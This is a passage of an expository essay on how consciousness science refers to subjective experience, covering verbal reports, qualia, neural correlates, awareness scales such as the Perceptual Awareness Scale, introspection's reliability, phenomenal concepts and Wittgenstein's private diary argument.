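# Referring to Subjective Experience in Consciousness Science: Verbal Reports and Theory-Mediated Descriptions

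## What an experiment on consciousness has to refer to

The science of consciousness studies how subjective experience, such as seeing a colour or being in pain, relates to what happens in the brain. It draws on neuroscience, psychology and the philosophy of mind, and took its present shape from about 1990, when neuroscientists began looking for the brain activity that accompanies particular experiences. Researchers doing this work have to specify which experience they are studying, which is difficult because only the person having an experience has access to it.

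In a simple example of the difficulty, two volunteers, Ana and Ben, each lie in a brain scanner, look at a patch of light with a wavelength of 510 nanometres, and say "green". The philosopher Johannes Kleiner uses light of the same wavelength as an example in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2020), and points out that one person's colour experience on seeing it may be very different from another's. Much of the vocabulary for describing Ana and Ben's situation comes from that paper.

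Four things are present in each session: the light, the experience, the word and the brain activity. A scientist can measure the light and hear the word. She can record the brain activity indirectly with a functional MRI scanner, which measures changes in blood flow that neuroscientists take as a sign of active neurons. She cannot observe the experience. She supposes that Ana has one because Ana says so, and that it resembles Ben's because they use the same word for the same light.

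Neuroscientists have run an experiment close to this one. Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels scanned people watching moving red, green or yellow rings, and trained classification algorithms to tell the colours apart from the activity patterns. They then scanned new people, mapped each new brain with black-and-white patterns only, and used the other people's brain activity to predict which colour each new person was seeing, according to the University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing* (2025). The study was small, with 15 people, three colours and two brightness levels. In Technology Networks' *Do we all see red the same way*, Bannert declined to conclude that one person's red looks like another's. Ana's and Ben's brain activity may well be alike at the millimetre scale that a scanner resolves. But to infer that their experiences are alike, a scientist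 needs a further principle connecting activity to experience, which she cannot get from the scans.

### Quale, report, label

Ana has a quale (plural qualia) that the scientist lacks. A quale is what an experience is like for the person having it, in this case how this green looks to Ana. Philosophers have often added to this definition. Some hold that qualia are intrinsic, so that what green is like does not depend on its resemblance to other colours, and some hold that nobody could quantify them. Kleiner uses the word only for features of experience that no reasonable method lets researchers identify across different people, which makes the difficulty of comparison part of the definition. The simpler definition is enough for Ana and Ben, and it leaves open whether anyone will ever be able to compare their qualia.

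The term "verbal report" covers what participants say about their experience, but also reports made without speech. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, review recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of patients, most of them with epilepsy. For them, a report is any explicit behaviour, spoken, manual or otherwise, that communicates a participant's subjective state. Examples include a button press with an agreed meaning and a rating on a four-point visibility scale.

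When Ana says "green" at a particular moment in the scan, she makes a report. The label is the word "green", which she will use again in other reports. Kleiner assumes that people give different experiences different labels, and give the same label to an experience that comes back. This requires an ability to recognise one's own experiences. His example is someone who tries artificial strawberry flavouring and finds that it tastes identical to a real strawberry. Ana's label therefore records a comparison among only her own experiences, not Ben's. They share the word because other people taught them both to say "green" in front of leaves and traffic lights. This teaching, or calibration, ties the word to the light but does not ensure that the light looks the same to both of them.

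"Green" is a coarse description even of one person's experience. Asked to pick out unique green, the green that looks neither bluish nor yellowish, people with normal colour vision place it anywhere from 490 to 555 nanometres, as Hansen recounts in *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation* (2016). Of 50 observers in one experiment he cites, 43 put it at 507 nanometres or below and 7 at 513 or above. The light that Ana and Ben see should therefore have looked slightly yellowish to most of them and slightly bluish to the rest, though presumably nearly all would have called it green. A scientist can find such differences by asking finer questions. Kleiner's doubt would remain, because Ana and Ben might agree on every comparison the scientist asks them to make and still, for all their answers show, see different colours.

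### First-person and third-person data

In *How can we construct a science of consciousness?* (2004), the philosopher David Chalmers sorts the evidence into two kinds. Third-person data concern behaviour and brain processes, which other people can observe. First-person data concern subjective experience, such as the look of a colour, a pain, a mental image or a passing thought. When someone listens to music, for example, a scientist can record the sound, its effects on the ear and the auditory cortex, the listener's movements and whatever the listener says. In Chalmers's view, a science of music that explained all of this but left out what it is like to hear the music would be seriously incomplete.

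Ana's "green" is a sound she produced at a certain second, which makes it a third-person datum like the blood flow. It is also testimony, which gives the scientist indirect access to a first-person datum that only Ana can access directly. Chalmers observes that researchers ordinarily treat such reports as testimony and suspend judgement only when they have some positive reason to think a report unreliable. They assume that other people have experiences and mostly describe them correctly, though how far that holds is a large, separate question. Chalmers compares this to the physicist's assumption that there is an external world and that perception reflects it, which nobody can test directly but which physics requires.

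One weakness of the comparison is that a physicist who doubts a colleague's reading can look at the dial, but nobody else can look at Ana's experience of green.

Some philosophers and scientists reject the scheme. On one view, for which Chalmers cites Daniel Dennett, only functions need explaining, such as how Ana tells light of 510 nanometres from light of 560 and how she produces the word. In the most extreme version of this view there are no first-person data at all, and an experimenter need refer only to Ana's behaviour and her brain. Love (2026), in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, instead holds that experience is irreducibly first-personal. Love argues that scientific findings have to be reproducible by any observer, whatever their perspective, so science cannot reach qualia and trying to explain them scientifically is a category error.

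Chalmers agrees with Love that third-person data could not wholly explain first-person data. But he thinks that the two vary together, and that scientists can describe how without reducing one to the other. Experimenters who ask Ana what she sees and compare her answer with the scan rely on something like this view, whether or not they would put it that way.

### Neural correlates and the basic experiment

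The charting has mostly been a search for neural correlates of consciousness, or NCCs, a programme that began with a proposal by Francis Crick and Christof Koch in 1990. An NCC is the smallest set of neural events sufficient for a given conscious experience. It has to be the smallest because Ana's whole brain is sufficient for her experience of green, and saying so explains nothing. Requiring sufficiency rules out activity that merely occurs whenever the experience does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) lists other things that correlate with an experience, including the typical causes of the NCC, its typical effects, and standing conditions such as an adequate supply of oxygen. "Correlate" is therefore an unfortunate name for what researchers are looking for.

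To find one, experimenters compare trials that differ in the experience and in as little else as possible. Suppose Ana now looks at a striped patch so faint that she notices it about half the time. The experimenter shows it to her hundreds of times at the same contrast, and each time Ana presses one button for "seen" or another for "unseen". The experimenter then sorts the brain recordings by her answers and looks for activity that differs between the two groups. Since the patch never changed, it cannot account for the difference.

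Stockart and colleagues call this the contrastive approach, and note that the stimulus does not always stay constant. Many experimenters have hidden a picture by flashing a second pattern, a mask, close to it in time, and made the picture visible on some trials by changing the mask's timing or duration. The displays then differed as well as the experiences. Faint stimuli avoid this problem. In one experiment that Stockart and colleagues review, six patients with electrodes mostly in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, looked at gratings near the limit of visibility. They could not prepare their answer until 650 milliseconds had passed, a delay meant to keep response preparation out of the comparison. Prefrontal activity was stronger for the gratings they reported seeing, regardless of the gratings' contrast. After some thirty years of such work, researchers still disagree about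 whether the prefrontal cortex belongs to the neural correlate.

Binocular rivalry is another way to hold the stimulus constant. When each eye receives a different image, the viewer usually sees the two alternately, although neither image changes. Nikos Logothetis trained monkeys to signal the switches while he recorded from their neurons. Chalmers reports that firing in the primary visual cortex followed the images more closely than the switches, while firing in the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of visual processing, changed strongly with the switches. The monkeys' trained bar presses stand in for verbal reports and are used for the same sorting as Ana's button presses.

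"Seen" and "unseen" are also labels, but to use them the experimenter needs to know only that Ana had some experience of the patch on one trial and none on another, not what the experience was like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats this as a question about generic consciousness, and separates it from questions about specific consciousness, such as why someone experiences one colour and not another. An experimenter who wants the neural correlate of experiencing green relies much more on the verbal label. If she pools Ana's "green" trials with Ben's and finds a pattern of activity common to both, she has found the correlate of one experience only if Ana and Ben use "green" for the same quale.

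### Two ways of saying which experience

Kleiner compares two ways a scientist can refer to experiences. In direct reference, the scientist describes them only by the labels people give them, with no theory in between. She records "green" at one moment and "blue" at the next, along with the brain activity at each. Because one person's "green" may name a different quale from another's, she may keep only those statements that would survive a change of names, and she then looks for links with the brain. In theory-mediated description, the scientist first proposes a law connecting experiences with physical states, then picks out an experience by its place in that law or by its relations to other experiences. Astronomers referred to Neptune in a similar way before anyone had identified it through a telescope, as whatever body was pulling Uranus off its predicted course. The scientist still has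 to make sure that the truth of her law does not depend on which names people use. Kleiner argues mathematically that this approach lets a scientist say more about individual qualia than labels alone allow.

Two features of experience make it hard to refer to, whether through verbal reports or theory-mediated descriptions. Ineffability is the degree to which an experience cannot be conveyed in words. Ana can say that this green is like grass and unlike brick, and still be unable to say how it looks. Privacy is the fact, if it is one, that only Ana has access to her experience.

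Kleiner deliberately treats ineffability and privacy together, since either is enough to make a feature of experience non-collatable, his term for a feature that no reasonable method can show two people to share. But a feature can have one property without the other. If Ana's tooth throbs six times in a minute, nobody else feels it, yet "six times" fully describes that feature of the pain. Conversely, if some device gave Ben all of Ana's experiences for an afternoon, her experience of green would no longer be private, but neither of them could describe it any better than before. Chalmers suggests developing a more refined language for experiences that people struggle to describe, such as those of music and emotion. Better language would not solve the problem of privacy, for which he imagines a "consciousness meter" that would reveal a person's experiences to everyone. He adds that nobody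 has such a meter because we lack a theory of consciousness.

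## What a verbal report is evidence of

Without a consciousness meter, a scientist has to infer Ana's experience from her answer, and several steps come between the two. Suppose the faint striped patch appears for a moment, Ana sees something, and a second later she presses the button for "seen". She has noticed the experience, kept it in mind until it was time to answer, decided which available category it belongs to, matched that category to a word or button, and responded. She can make a mistake at any of these steps, and the scientist can't tell from the button press which step went wrong.

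### From the experience to the answer

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) proposed a model of the early steps in producing a report. Whatever a person attends to enters short-term memory, which holds about four familiar items, and she can report it directly only while it is there. Part of it passes into long-term memory, from which she can sometimes retrieve it later. If she multiplies 17 by 45 in her head, she can report the intermediate result 315 because she had to hold it in short-term memory. If she adds 3 and 4, she has no intermediate result to report because she retrieves the answer in one step.

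On this model, Ana cannot report from memory what she never noticed. If an experimenter asks her about it anyway, she is likely to work out a plausible answer. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment in which players of a wheel of fortune saw patterns that signalled whether they were about to win. One boy had been predicting the results correctly, but when the experimenters asked how winning patterns differed from losing ones, he said he did not know. When they pressed him, he described a difference that did not match the real signals.

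Memory also adds errors. Ana sees hundreds of nearly identical patches, so if the scientist waits until the end of the session to ask about the fortieth, Ana may have forgotten it or may recall a different one.

A participant who is asked whether she saw a striped pattern has to decide how much of an experience counts as seeing it. If she glimpsed something but made out no stripes, she might say yes, while another participant with the same glimpse might say no because he sets a higher threshold. Psychologists call this threshold a response criterion. *The Mismeasure of Consciousness* (Michel 2019) explains the difficulty through signal detection theory, in which a yes-or-no answer depends on both the sensory evidence and the criterion. An experimenter who finds that one participant says "seen" more often than another therefore cannot conclude that she sees more, since she may only have a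 lower criterion.

Ana then has to recode her visual experience before she can name it, which takes time and attention, and choose a term that the scientist will understand. Even a well-chosen word leaves out part of the experience, but that is a separate problem. Finally, she may hit the wrong button, say what she thinks the scientist hopes to hear, or hold back because a wrong answer would have bad consequences for her. Reporting also produces brain activity, which complicates any search for the neural correlates of consciousness.

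### Reporting during and afterwards

People can report while they are doing something (concurrent reports) or later (retrospective reports). Concurrent reports leave less time for forgetting, but talking might alter whatever the person is talking about. Ericsson and Simon predicted that it would not if people said only what they were already attending to. In one experiment they reviewed, people saw a series of pairs of letters and had to work out which feature, such as size or colour, separated the right letter from the wrong one. The 40 people who thought aloud solved about as many problems as the 20 who worked in silence, but took roughly 50 per cent longer. Asking for reasons had a larger effect. People who had to justify each move while practising the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players shift disks between pegs, later solved a harder version in fewer moves than people who practised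 without giving reasons.

However, in one later set of four tasks, thinking aloud changed how accurately people performed in two. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) nevertheless favours concurrent reports over retrospective ones, at least for decision making, where they yielded more separate statements and more insight into the steps of a decision.

A well-known 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gathered many experiments in which people misidentified the causes of their own behaviour. Ericsson and Simon replied that the participants had often faced questions that no memory could answer, such as why they had behaved differently from people in another group. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know what their current sensations are, so "green" and "seen" would seem to be some of the safest reports anyone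 can give.

But Ericsson and Simon defended the accuracy of reports by comparing them with behaviour. In a card-sorting experiment they cite, participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Anyone can check which pile a card is in, but no one can check how green looks to Ana in the same way.

### Mistakes about one's own experience

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2007) questions how reliable people's reports of their current sensations are. He argues that people make large mistakes about their experience while they are having it, even when they are calm and paying attention.

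Schwitzgebel's best example concerns vision. If you ask people how much of a desk they see sharply at any one moment, most describe a fairly wide area. Yet the eye picks up fine detail only within one or two degrees of the point it is aimed at, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. He borrows a demonstration from Daniel Dennett, in which you stare straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side. You will probably have to bring it very close to the centre before you can tell a jack from a queen.

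Schwitzgebel concedes that the card trick shows only that people overestimate what they can detect, and that experience might be richer than detection. So he also asks people to attend to parts of the scene they are not looking at. Most conclude that clarity falls off within a few degrees, and say they were wrong before. He suspects that they had looked straight at the stapler, then the pen, and concluded that everything was clear at once. Their first judgement may have been right and the second wrong, but he replies that introspection would then have failed on the second attempt.

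Experts also disagree about their own experience. At a 2002 seminar for philosophers of mind, participants voted 17 to 8 that thinking has a feel of its own, beyond any images or inner speech that come with it. Schwitzgebel doubts that both sides were right about themselves, because he finds it hard to believe that people so alike in body and behaviour could differ so much in experience. He thinks people are confident about their inner lives mainly because nobody is in a position to correct them.

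He makes an exception for vivid pains and for bright colours seen straight on, which he agrees are hard to get badly wrong. Ana's report of "green" falls under this exception, but it isn't obvious that her report of "seen" for a patch at the edge of visibility does.

### Standardising the report

Experimenters can reduce these risks but not remove them. They ask for a report straight after each trial, so that the memory has little time to fade. They offer a fixed set of answers, explain what each one means, and have people practise before the real trials.

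For visual experience, many researchers now use the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard introduced in 2004. They had five participants devise their own scale for describing briefly flashed shapes, suggesting only that it run from no experience to a clear image. All five ended up with four categories, which they worded differently but agreed on the meaning of. The second category, "brief glimpse", was for a sense of having seen something without any idea of its shape or colour. With this scale, Ana can report a glimpse without deciding whether it counts as seeing.

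Two common alternatives are to ask people how confident they are that they identified the stimulus correctly and to have them bet on it. Sandberg, Timmermans and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring consciousness*, compared all three methods. They randomly assigned 36 people, 12 to each method. On every trial a circle, square, diamond or triangle appeared for 16 to 192 milliseconds, followed by a mask that combined all four shapes. Participants pressed a key to identify the shape and then gave a rating from one to four. Guessing would give 25 per cent correct. Each participant did 48 practice trials and 336 test trials.

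| Scale | What participants rated | Lowest and highest ratings | Correct at the lowest rating | Odds of a correct answer, per step up the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual Awareness Scale | Clarity of the experience | "No experience"; "A clear experience" | 27.9% | × 6.29 |
| Confidence rating | Confidence in the answer | "Not confident at all"; "Very confident" | 36.6% | × 3.82 |
| Wager (imaginary money) | Willingness to bet on the answer | €5; €20 | 42.0% | × 3.94 |

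People who chose "no experience" on the Perceptual Awareness Scale did barely better than chance. People who said they were not confident at all were right more than a third of the time, and those who placed the lowest bet did better still. These extra correct answers may come from information that participants picked up unconsciously, or from faint experiences that the scale did not lead them to report. Sandberg and colleagues reasoned that, other things being equal, the scale that leaves the fewest unexplained correct answers captures the most of what people experience, so they preferred the Perceptual Awareness Scale.

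The groups also used their scales differently. Participants who rated clarity often chose the middle options, and "a vague experience" was their most frequent answer at 80 milliseconds. Those who bet mostly chose €5 or €20. An experimenter with only the bets could easily conclude that awareness is all-or-nothing, while one with only the clarity ratings could conclude that it comes in degrees. Sandberg and colleagues' explanation is that participants do what they are told. Someone who has to bet treats the task as gambling, and may bet low for fear of losing even when she saw something.

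A different group of 12 people used each scale, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Even so, the gap at the lowest rating is large enough to make it hard to treat confidence as a substitute for a description of the experience.

### The coordination problem

Sandberg and colleagues judged the scales partly by how closely ratings followed correct answers. That test makes sense only if correct answers are themselves a sign of awareness, which also has to be established. Michel calls this the problem of coordination, a term from the philosophy of measurement, and illustrates it with the thermometer. To get a temperature from the height of a column of mercury, you need a theory of how mercury expands as it warms, but to confirm that theory, you need to measure temperature. Consistent readings would not be enough, because an instrument's readings could vary reliably with distance from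 the Eiffel Tower without measuring temperature.

Ana's "vague experience" is a reading in this sense, and the scientist who concludes that she was slightly conscious of the patch is interpreting it. Most critics of awareness scales have questioned their accuracy, meaning how close the readings come to the true value. Michel questions their validity, meaning whether the readings concern consciousness at all. He suspects that the ratings vary with the clarity of the thing seen rather than with how conscious the person is of it. Ana could be fully conscious of a blurred photograph. And if her visual system builds a sharper image of a shape, she will probably identify the shape better and also rate it as clearer, whether or not she is any more conscious of it. The link between ratings and correct answers would then not be evidence about degrees of consciousness.

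The distinction matters for finding the neural correlates of consciousness. Several experimenters have found that an electrical signal recorded towards the back of the head, about 200 milliseconds after a stimulus, varies with ratings on the Perceptual Awareness Scale. Michel points out that this signal might be the correlate of clarity and that consciousness might arise later.

To rule this out, a researcher would need a second measure of consciousness, which she would also have to validate. Supporters of the scale often appeal to participants' reports instead. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* (Boly, 2026), for example, describes the scale as "rigorously validated by subjective reports". If several people independently settle on the same four grades, they can evidently tell four grades apart, but this doesn't answer Michel's question of what the grades measure.

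In *No validity without a theory*, Skóra, Del Pin and colleagues (2021) reply that Michel's conclusion follows only on theoretical assumptions that he should state and that supporters of the scale probably reject. They also ask for clearer use of terms such as "levels" of consciousness. Someone who thinks that being clearer is the same as being more conscious will see no gap between an experience's clarity and its degree of consciousness. The reply is fair, but it makes the scale's validity depend on a theory of consciousness, and researchers had hoped to use the scale to test such theories. Michel's objection also seems weaker at the bottom of the scale than at the top, because a person who has no experience of a shape has no experience of it that could be clear or blurred.

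### Experience, belief or stimulus

Suppose that the experimenter leaves the screen blank on a few trials, and Ana presses "seen" on one of them. She may have had a faint experience of stripes, or only formed the belief that she did. She is wrong if judged by what was on the screen. People who disagree about what reports are about will treat this button press differently.

Chalmers treats a verbal report as testimony about an experience. Ellia, Hendren and colleagues, including the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, make the best case for this view in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* (2021). They think that reports are worth collecting only because people have experiences to report, so an experimenter who counts only what people can report has this backwards. They imagine someone watching a dark screen on which dozens of dashed ovals flash at once. She can say that there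 were many ovals all over the screen, but not where each one was. If the experimenter credits her with seeing only the few she can locate, he is measuring the limits of her attention and memory rather than what the screen looked like to her.

Overgaard (2003) argues in *On the theoretical and methodological foundations for a science of consciousness* that every scientific observation begins as some observer's experience, so if we accept a geologist's report about isotopes in a rock, we ought to accept a participant's report about what she sees. The cases differ, though, because other geologists can examine the rock, but no one else can directly examine the participant's experience.

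The more serious difficulty is that even if reports generally depend on experience, a particular report may not come from the experience it describes. Ellia and colleagues accept this, calling reports convenient proxies. They think it sensible to say "I am seeing it, so I can say it" but absurd to reason in the opposite direction, from report to experience. Yet the scientist has to reason this way on every trial. When Ana presses "seen" at a blank screen, the scientist cannot use the principle that experience comes first to determine whether she had the experience she reported.

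Dennett avoids the problem by treating Ana as the authority on how things seem to her while leaving open whether she is right. He calls this approach heterophenomenology, the study of another person's experience rather than one's own. The experimenter asks why Ana says that she experiences stripes, rather than why she experiences them, and looks for the answer in her brain, behaviour and surroundings. Dennett adds that psychologists have always worked this way. The main advantage of the approach is that Ana's reports are still usable data if she is mistaken. If people believe that they see the whole desk sharply, a theory of vision should explain why they believe it, even if the belief is false.

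Schwitzgebel's essay suggests a reply by separating two uses of the word "appears". Someone who says "it appears that the Democrats are headed for defeat" is only offering an opinion. Someone who says "the top line appears longer", knowing that the lines are equal, is describing how they look. Ana may have authority over her opinions, but she can still be wrong about how things look to her. Schwitzgebel even thinks it possible that people dream without any experience of colour and merely judge, in the dream, that the carpet is red. A heterophenomenologist would record the same belief whether or not the dreamer experienced colour. Ellia and colleagues would say that this leaves out the thing that needed explaining, while Dennett holds that nothing has been left out. They disagree about whether there are any first-person data beyond beliefs, and more button presses will not settle that.

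The remaining option, which comes from Kleiner's point about calibration, is that a report concerns the stimulus. If Ben's red and green qualia had been swapped since birth, he would still have learned to call leaves green, because his teachers corrected him by looking at the leaf. So when he and Ana both say "green", a scientist can infer only that similar light reached their eyes.

This is persuasive about what a shared word conveys between people, but it can't fully account for reports. In binocular rivalry the images stay the same while the reports change. Most people learn colour words for coloured things, yet some people with synaesthesia report colours when they look at letters printed in black. According to Tsuchiya, Saigo and Phillips (2023), in *An adjunction hypothesis between qualia and reports*, people used to distrust synaesthetes' reports, but accumulated evidence has since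 made synaesthesia an accepted subject in neuroscience. Kleiner's account allows for such cases, since a scientist can learn about the light from the word "green" when she compares Ana's report with Ben's, and about a recurring experience when she compares it with one Ana gave an hour earlier.

### Reports as a coherent approximation

Tsuchiya and colleagues think researchers have been too quick either to treat reports as faithful copies of experience or to dismiss them as hopeless. They propose that qualia and reports form an adjunction, a relation from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures and the mappings between them. Roughly, two systems form an adjunction when you can translate between them in both directions. A round trip may not return you to where you started, but the errors follow a strict rule.

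Their simplest example uses numbers. Take any real number and round it up to a whole number, so that 2.3 becomes 3. To go back, read the 3 as a real number. You started at 2.3 and finished at 3, so the round trip has lost something. But it never takes you to a smaller number, and it never reverses the order of two numbers. More exactly, for every real number *x* and whole number *n*, writing ⌈*x*⌉ for *x* rounded up,

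⌈*x*⌉ ≤ *n* if and only if *x* ≤ *n*.

You can answer any question of the form "is it at most *n*?" from the rounded number alone, and the answer will be right.

In the case of experience, the shades between white and black that Ana can experience take the place of the real numbers, and the labels "white", "grey" and "black" take the place of the whole numbers. Both sets are ordered from lighter to darker. A mapping that Tsuchiya and colleagues call Respond takes each shade to its label, and a second mapping, Infer, takes each label back to a shade that represents it. If the two form an adjunction, a shade's label is no darker than "grey" exactly when the shade is no darker than the one Infer gives for "grey". Respond preserves the order from light to dark, but it loses the particular shade and anything about how it looks beyond its place in the order. A stricter relation, isomorphism, would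 require a separate label for every shade, which people do not have.

The definition is more demanding than the informal description suggests. In the number example the round trip always goes up, so here it must always lead to a shade at least as dark as the original. Infer therefore has to return the darkest shade that each label covers. Tsuchiya and colleagues instead describe Infer as picking the most representative shade. The condition holds in their worked example because it uses black, where the most typical shade is also the darkest. But most people asked for a typical grey would presumably choose one from the middle of the range. The round trip would then turn a darker grey into a lighter one, and the condition would fail.

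If the adjunction holds for darkness, people who reconstruct a shade from its label should never choose one lighter than the original, and errors in both directions would count against it. Tsuchiya and colleagues do not set out this test and report no data of their own, but they suggest broader experiments. In one, a participant glimpses an array of letters and says which ones she saw and how confident she is. A second person reconstructs her experience from that description, and the participant scores the reconstruction. In another, people type words describing a briefly shown photograph, and a separate group picks whatever best matches the words. Tsuchiya and colleagues expect the deviations to be "coherent", but admit that a way to measure them still has to be worked out.

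The photograph experiment would start with a picture and could also end with one, so a close match between them might show only that words convey information about pictures. The letter experiment comes closer to testing the hypothesis because the person who had the experience judges the reconstruction, although the score she gives is another report.

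## Whether a word can refer directly to an experience

The scientist treats Ana's labels as labels of her experience, however roughly they approximate it, and takes "green" to refer to something only Ana has access to. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a word can do that. They discuss this question using the term "direct reference", which also fits the method of describing experiences by labels alone. An argument against direct reference in one sense can therefore look like an argument against it in the other.

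### Three meanings of "direct reference"

In the philosophy of language, a name refers directly if it is not short for a description. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know him only as the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Saul Kripke imagined that Gödel had stolen the proof from an unknown man called Schmidt. People who used the name "Gödel" would still have been talking about Gödel, so the name cannot mean "whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete". David Kaplan made a related claim about words such as "this". Each has a rule that determines what it refers to, which Kaplan called its character. "This" refers roughly to whatever the speaker is pointing at, but what the speaker says is about the object, not the pointing.

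Philosophers of mind often mean something stronger by direct reference. A phenomenal concept is a concept of an experience that a person gains by having that experience. On some accounts, it refers by means of the experience itself, which forms part of the thought. Russell held a view of this kind, that a person could name, in the strict sense, only what she was acquainted with, such as the white patch now in her visual field. He accepted that the vocabulary of a logically perfect language would then be largely private to one speaker, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* recounts.

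The method Kleiner describes, in which the scientist sets Ana's labels beside her scans, is much more modest. When Kleiner builds a mathematical space to represent experience, he fills it with labels rather than experiences, to avoid assuming that anyone has a well-defined way of referring to another person's qualia.

The scientist can use this method whatever she thinks of names or phenomenal concepts. If Kripke is wrong and Ana's "green" is short for "the way leaves look to me", Ana will still press the same key at the same moments, so the data will be the same. If nobody has phenomenal concepts and Ana has only a knack for sorting her experiences, that knack is enough to produce consistent labels. And if Ana does have a concept that captures exactly how green looks, the scientist can't use it, because Ana gives her only the word. The method requires Ana to give the same label when she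 has the same experience again. The philosophical questions matter again when the scientist wants to say what the labels refer to.

### Mary and four ways of thinking about red

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a neuroscientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has only ever seen in black and white. When she finally sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson inferred that some facts are not physical. He later retracted the argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* records, but Mary is still a good test case. For any way of thinking about the experience of red, we can ask whether she already had it before she saw red.

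Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, distinguishes four ways of referring to an experience. He also considers a person who does not know that their red and green experiences are swapped, and who lives among people whose experiences are not.

| Way of thinking about the experience | Could Mary use it for red before seeing red? | What it picks out for the person with the swap |
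|---|---|---|
| "The experience red things usually cause in us" | Yes | The experience other people have |
| "The experience red things cause in me" | Yes | Her own experience |
| "This quality", while attending to it | No | Her own experience |
| A pure phenomenal concept of the quality, as the quality it is | No | Her own experience |

In her room, Mary can correctly believe that tomatoes cause red experiences, since "red experiences" refers to whatever experiences tomatoes turn out to cause. She can't think "this quality" about red until she sees something red. "This quality" then refers, as Kaplan described, to whatever quality she is attending to.

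Chalmers argues that Mary also gains a concept beyond "this quality". He compares her with Jack, whose friend Jill shows him her favourite shape, a circle. Jack could have thought "her favourite shape is this shape" whatever she had shown him, but "this shape is a circle" is informative. Similarly, Mary can think that this quality, the one she is attending to, is *such-and-such*, where "such-and-such" expresses her new grasp of how red looks. English has no ordinary word for that concept. Mary's thought is informative because she could not have worked out in advance that she would be attending to this quality and not some other. Chalmers concludes that this pure concept differs from "this quality", even though both refer to the same thing.

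Ana learned the word "green" from green things, so when she says it, she does not convey a pure concept to the scientist. Chalmers thinks that public words for experiences always refer through a relation to objects, behaviour or an act of pointing. He leaves open whether "a green experience" means the kind of experience that green things cause in the speaker's community or the kind they cause in the speaker.

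The swap matters more to an experimenter. Suppose Ben is the one whose experiences are swapped. If "green" has the communal meaning, his report of a green experience is false and he has no way of knowing. If it has the individual meaning, his report is true but refers to a different quale from Ana's. Either way, the experimenter cannot pool their trials as cases of one experience.

All this assumes, as Chalmers acknowledges, that truths about experience cannot be deduced by reasoning alone from truths about brains and behaviour. Philosophers who reject this assumption typically say that Mary learns no new fact, or that she only gains abilities, and they do not need a pure concept. Others accept phenomenal concepts but deny that they refer directly. According to *A descriptivist theory of phenomenal concepts*, they are descriptions that contain a demonstrative for something perceived. Mary's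 new concept would then be something like "the experience of seeing *that* colour", and it would refer to her experience through the tomato, much as the public word does.

### How physicalists explain Mary's new concept

Many physicalists, who hold that the world is entirely physical, agree that Mary learns something. According to *What is a Phenomenal Concept?*, they think she gains new concepts of neural or functional properties that she had already studied under other descriptions. They then have to explain how someone could think about a brain property without realising it is one.

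Brian Loar held that phenomenal concepts are recognitional. *Introduction to Consciousness and Content; a book of essays by Brian Loar* gives the example of a person who sips a red wine and notices a tangy sensation, then a sour one. Her concept of the tangy sensation has the form "is of that kind", and she has it because she could recognize another instance. She need not know anything else about the kind, including that it is physical.

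In *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, David Papineau objects that if a concept refers to whatever its owner would recognise as falling under it, she can never misrecognise anything. The objection also matters for Ana, because a label she could not misapply would carry no information about whether her experience had really come back.

In a 2002 book, Papineau proposed a quotational account, on which a phenomenal concept has the form "the experience:" followed by a blank. The thinker fills the blank with an experience she is having or one she recreates in imagination. Written quotation marks work similarly, since they refer to a word by displaying it. Papineau later gave up this account, partly because Mary could truly think, some time after seeing a red rose, "I am not now having *that* experience, or imagining it". On the quotational account this thought could not be true, because she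 would have to have or imagine the experience to think about it.

He kept the idea that thinking about an experience normally involves a version of that experience, but changed his account of what makes the thought refer to it. When you see a bird in the garden, your visual system stores a sensory template, which later sightings reactivate. You can use the same template to think about that particular bird, its species, or your visual experience of it. Which of these you are thinking about depends on which facts you are disposed to carry over to the next encounter. If you note that it has a missing claw, you mean the individual bird. If you note that it eats seeds, you probably mean the species. If you note that it goes fuzzy when you are tired and stops when you close your eyes, you mean the experience. You can also open a mental "file" on the thing, separate from the template, and so think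 about it without perceiving or imagining it.

Papineau holds that a perceptual concept generally refers to whatever gave rise to it, and that its owner may be quite bad at recognising that thing. This is more useful to an experimenter than Loar's account, because if Ana's concept gets its reference from the experiences that first gave rise to it, she can later apply it correctly or incorrectly. Physicalists and dualists can both accept this. They disagree about what kind of property the quale is, but the experimenter can collect labels without settling that.

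### The diary and the beetle

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains the best-known argument that a word cannot get its meaning from a private experience at all. Wittgenstein imagines someone who wants to keep a diary of a certain sensation and writes "S" on each day that it occurs. The argument is very compressed, but its steps are roughly these:

1. The diarist's language is private in a strong sense. Its words refer to what only she can know, so nobody else could ever understand them. A secret code like the one in Samuel Pepys's diary does not qualify, because other people can crack it.
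2. She cannot define "S" in words she already has, since "S" would then get its meaning from a public language. She therefore concentrates on the sensation while writing "S", as if pointing to it inwardly.
3. A definition has to settle how she will use the sign afterwards. Her ceremony succeeds only if it leads her to remember the connection between "S" and the sensation correctly.
4. She has no standard by which to tell remembering it correctly from merely seeming to. In Wittgenstein's words, "whatever is going to seem right to me is right".
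5. Where there is no difference between seeming right and being right, there is no such thing as using "S" correctly. The sign therefore means nothing, even to her.

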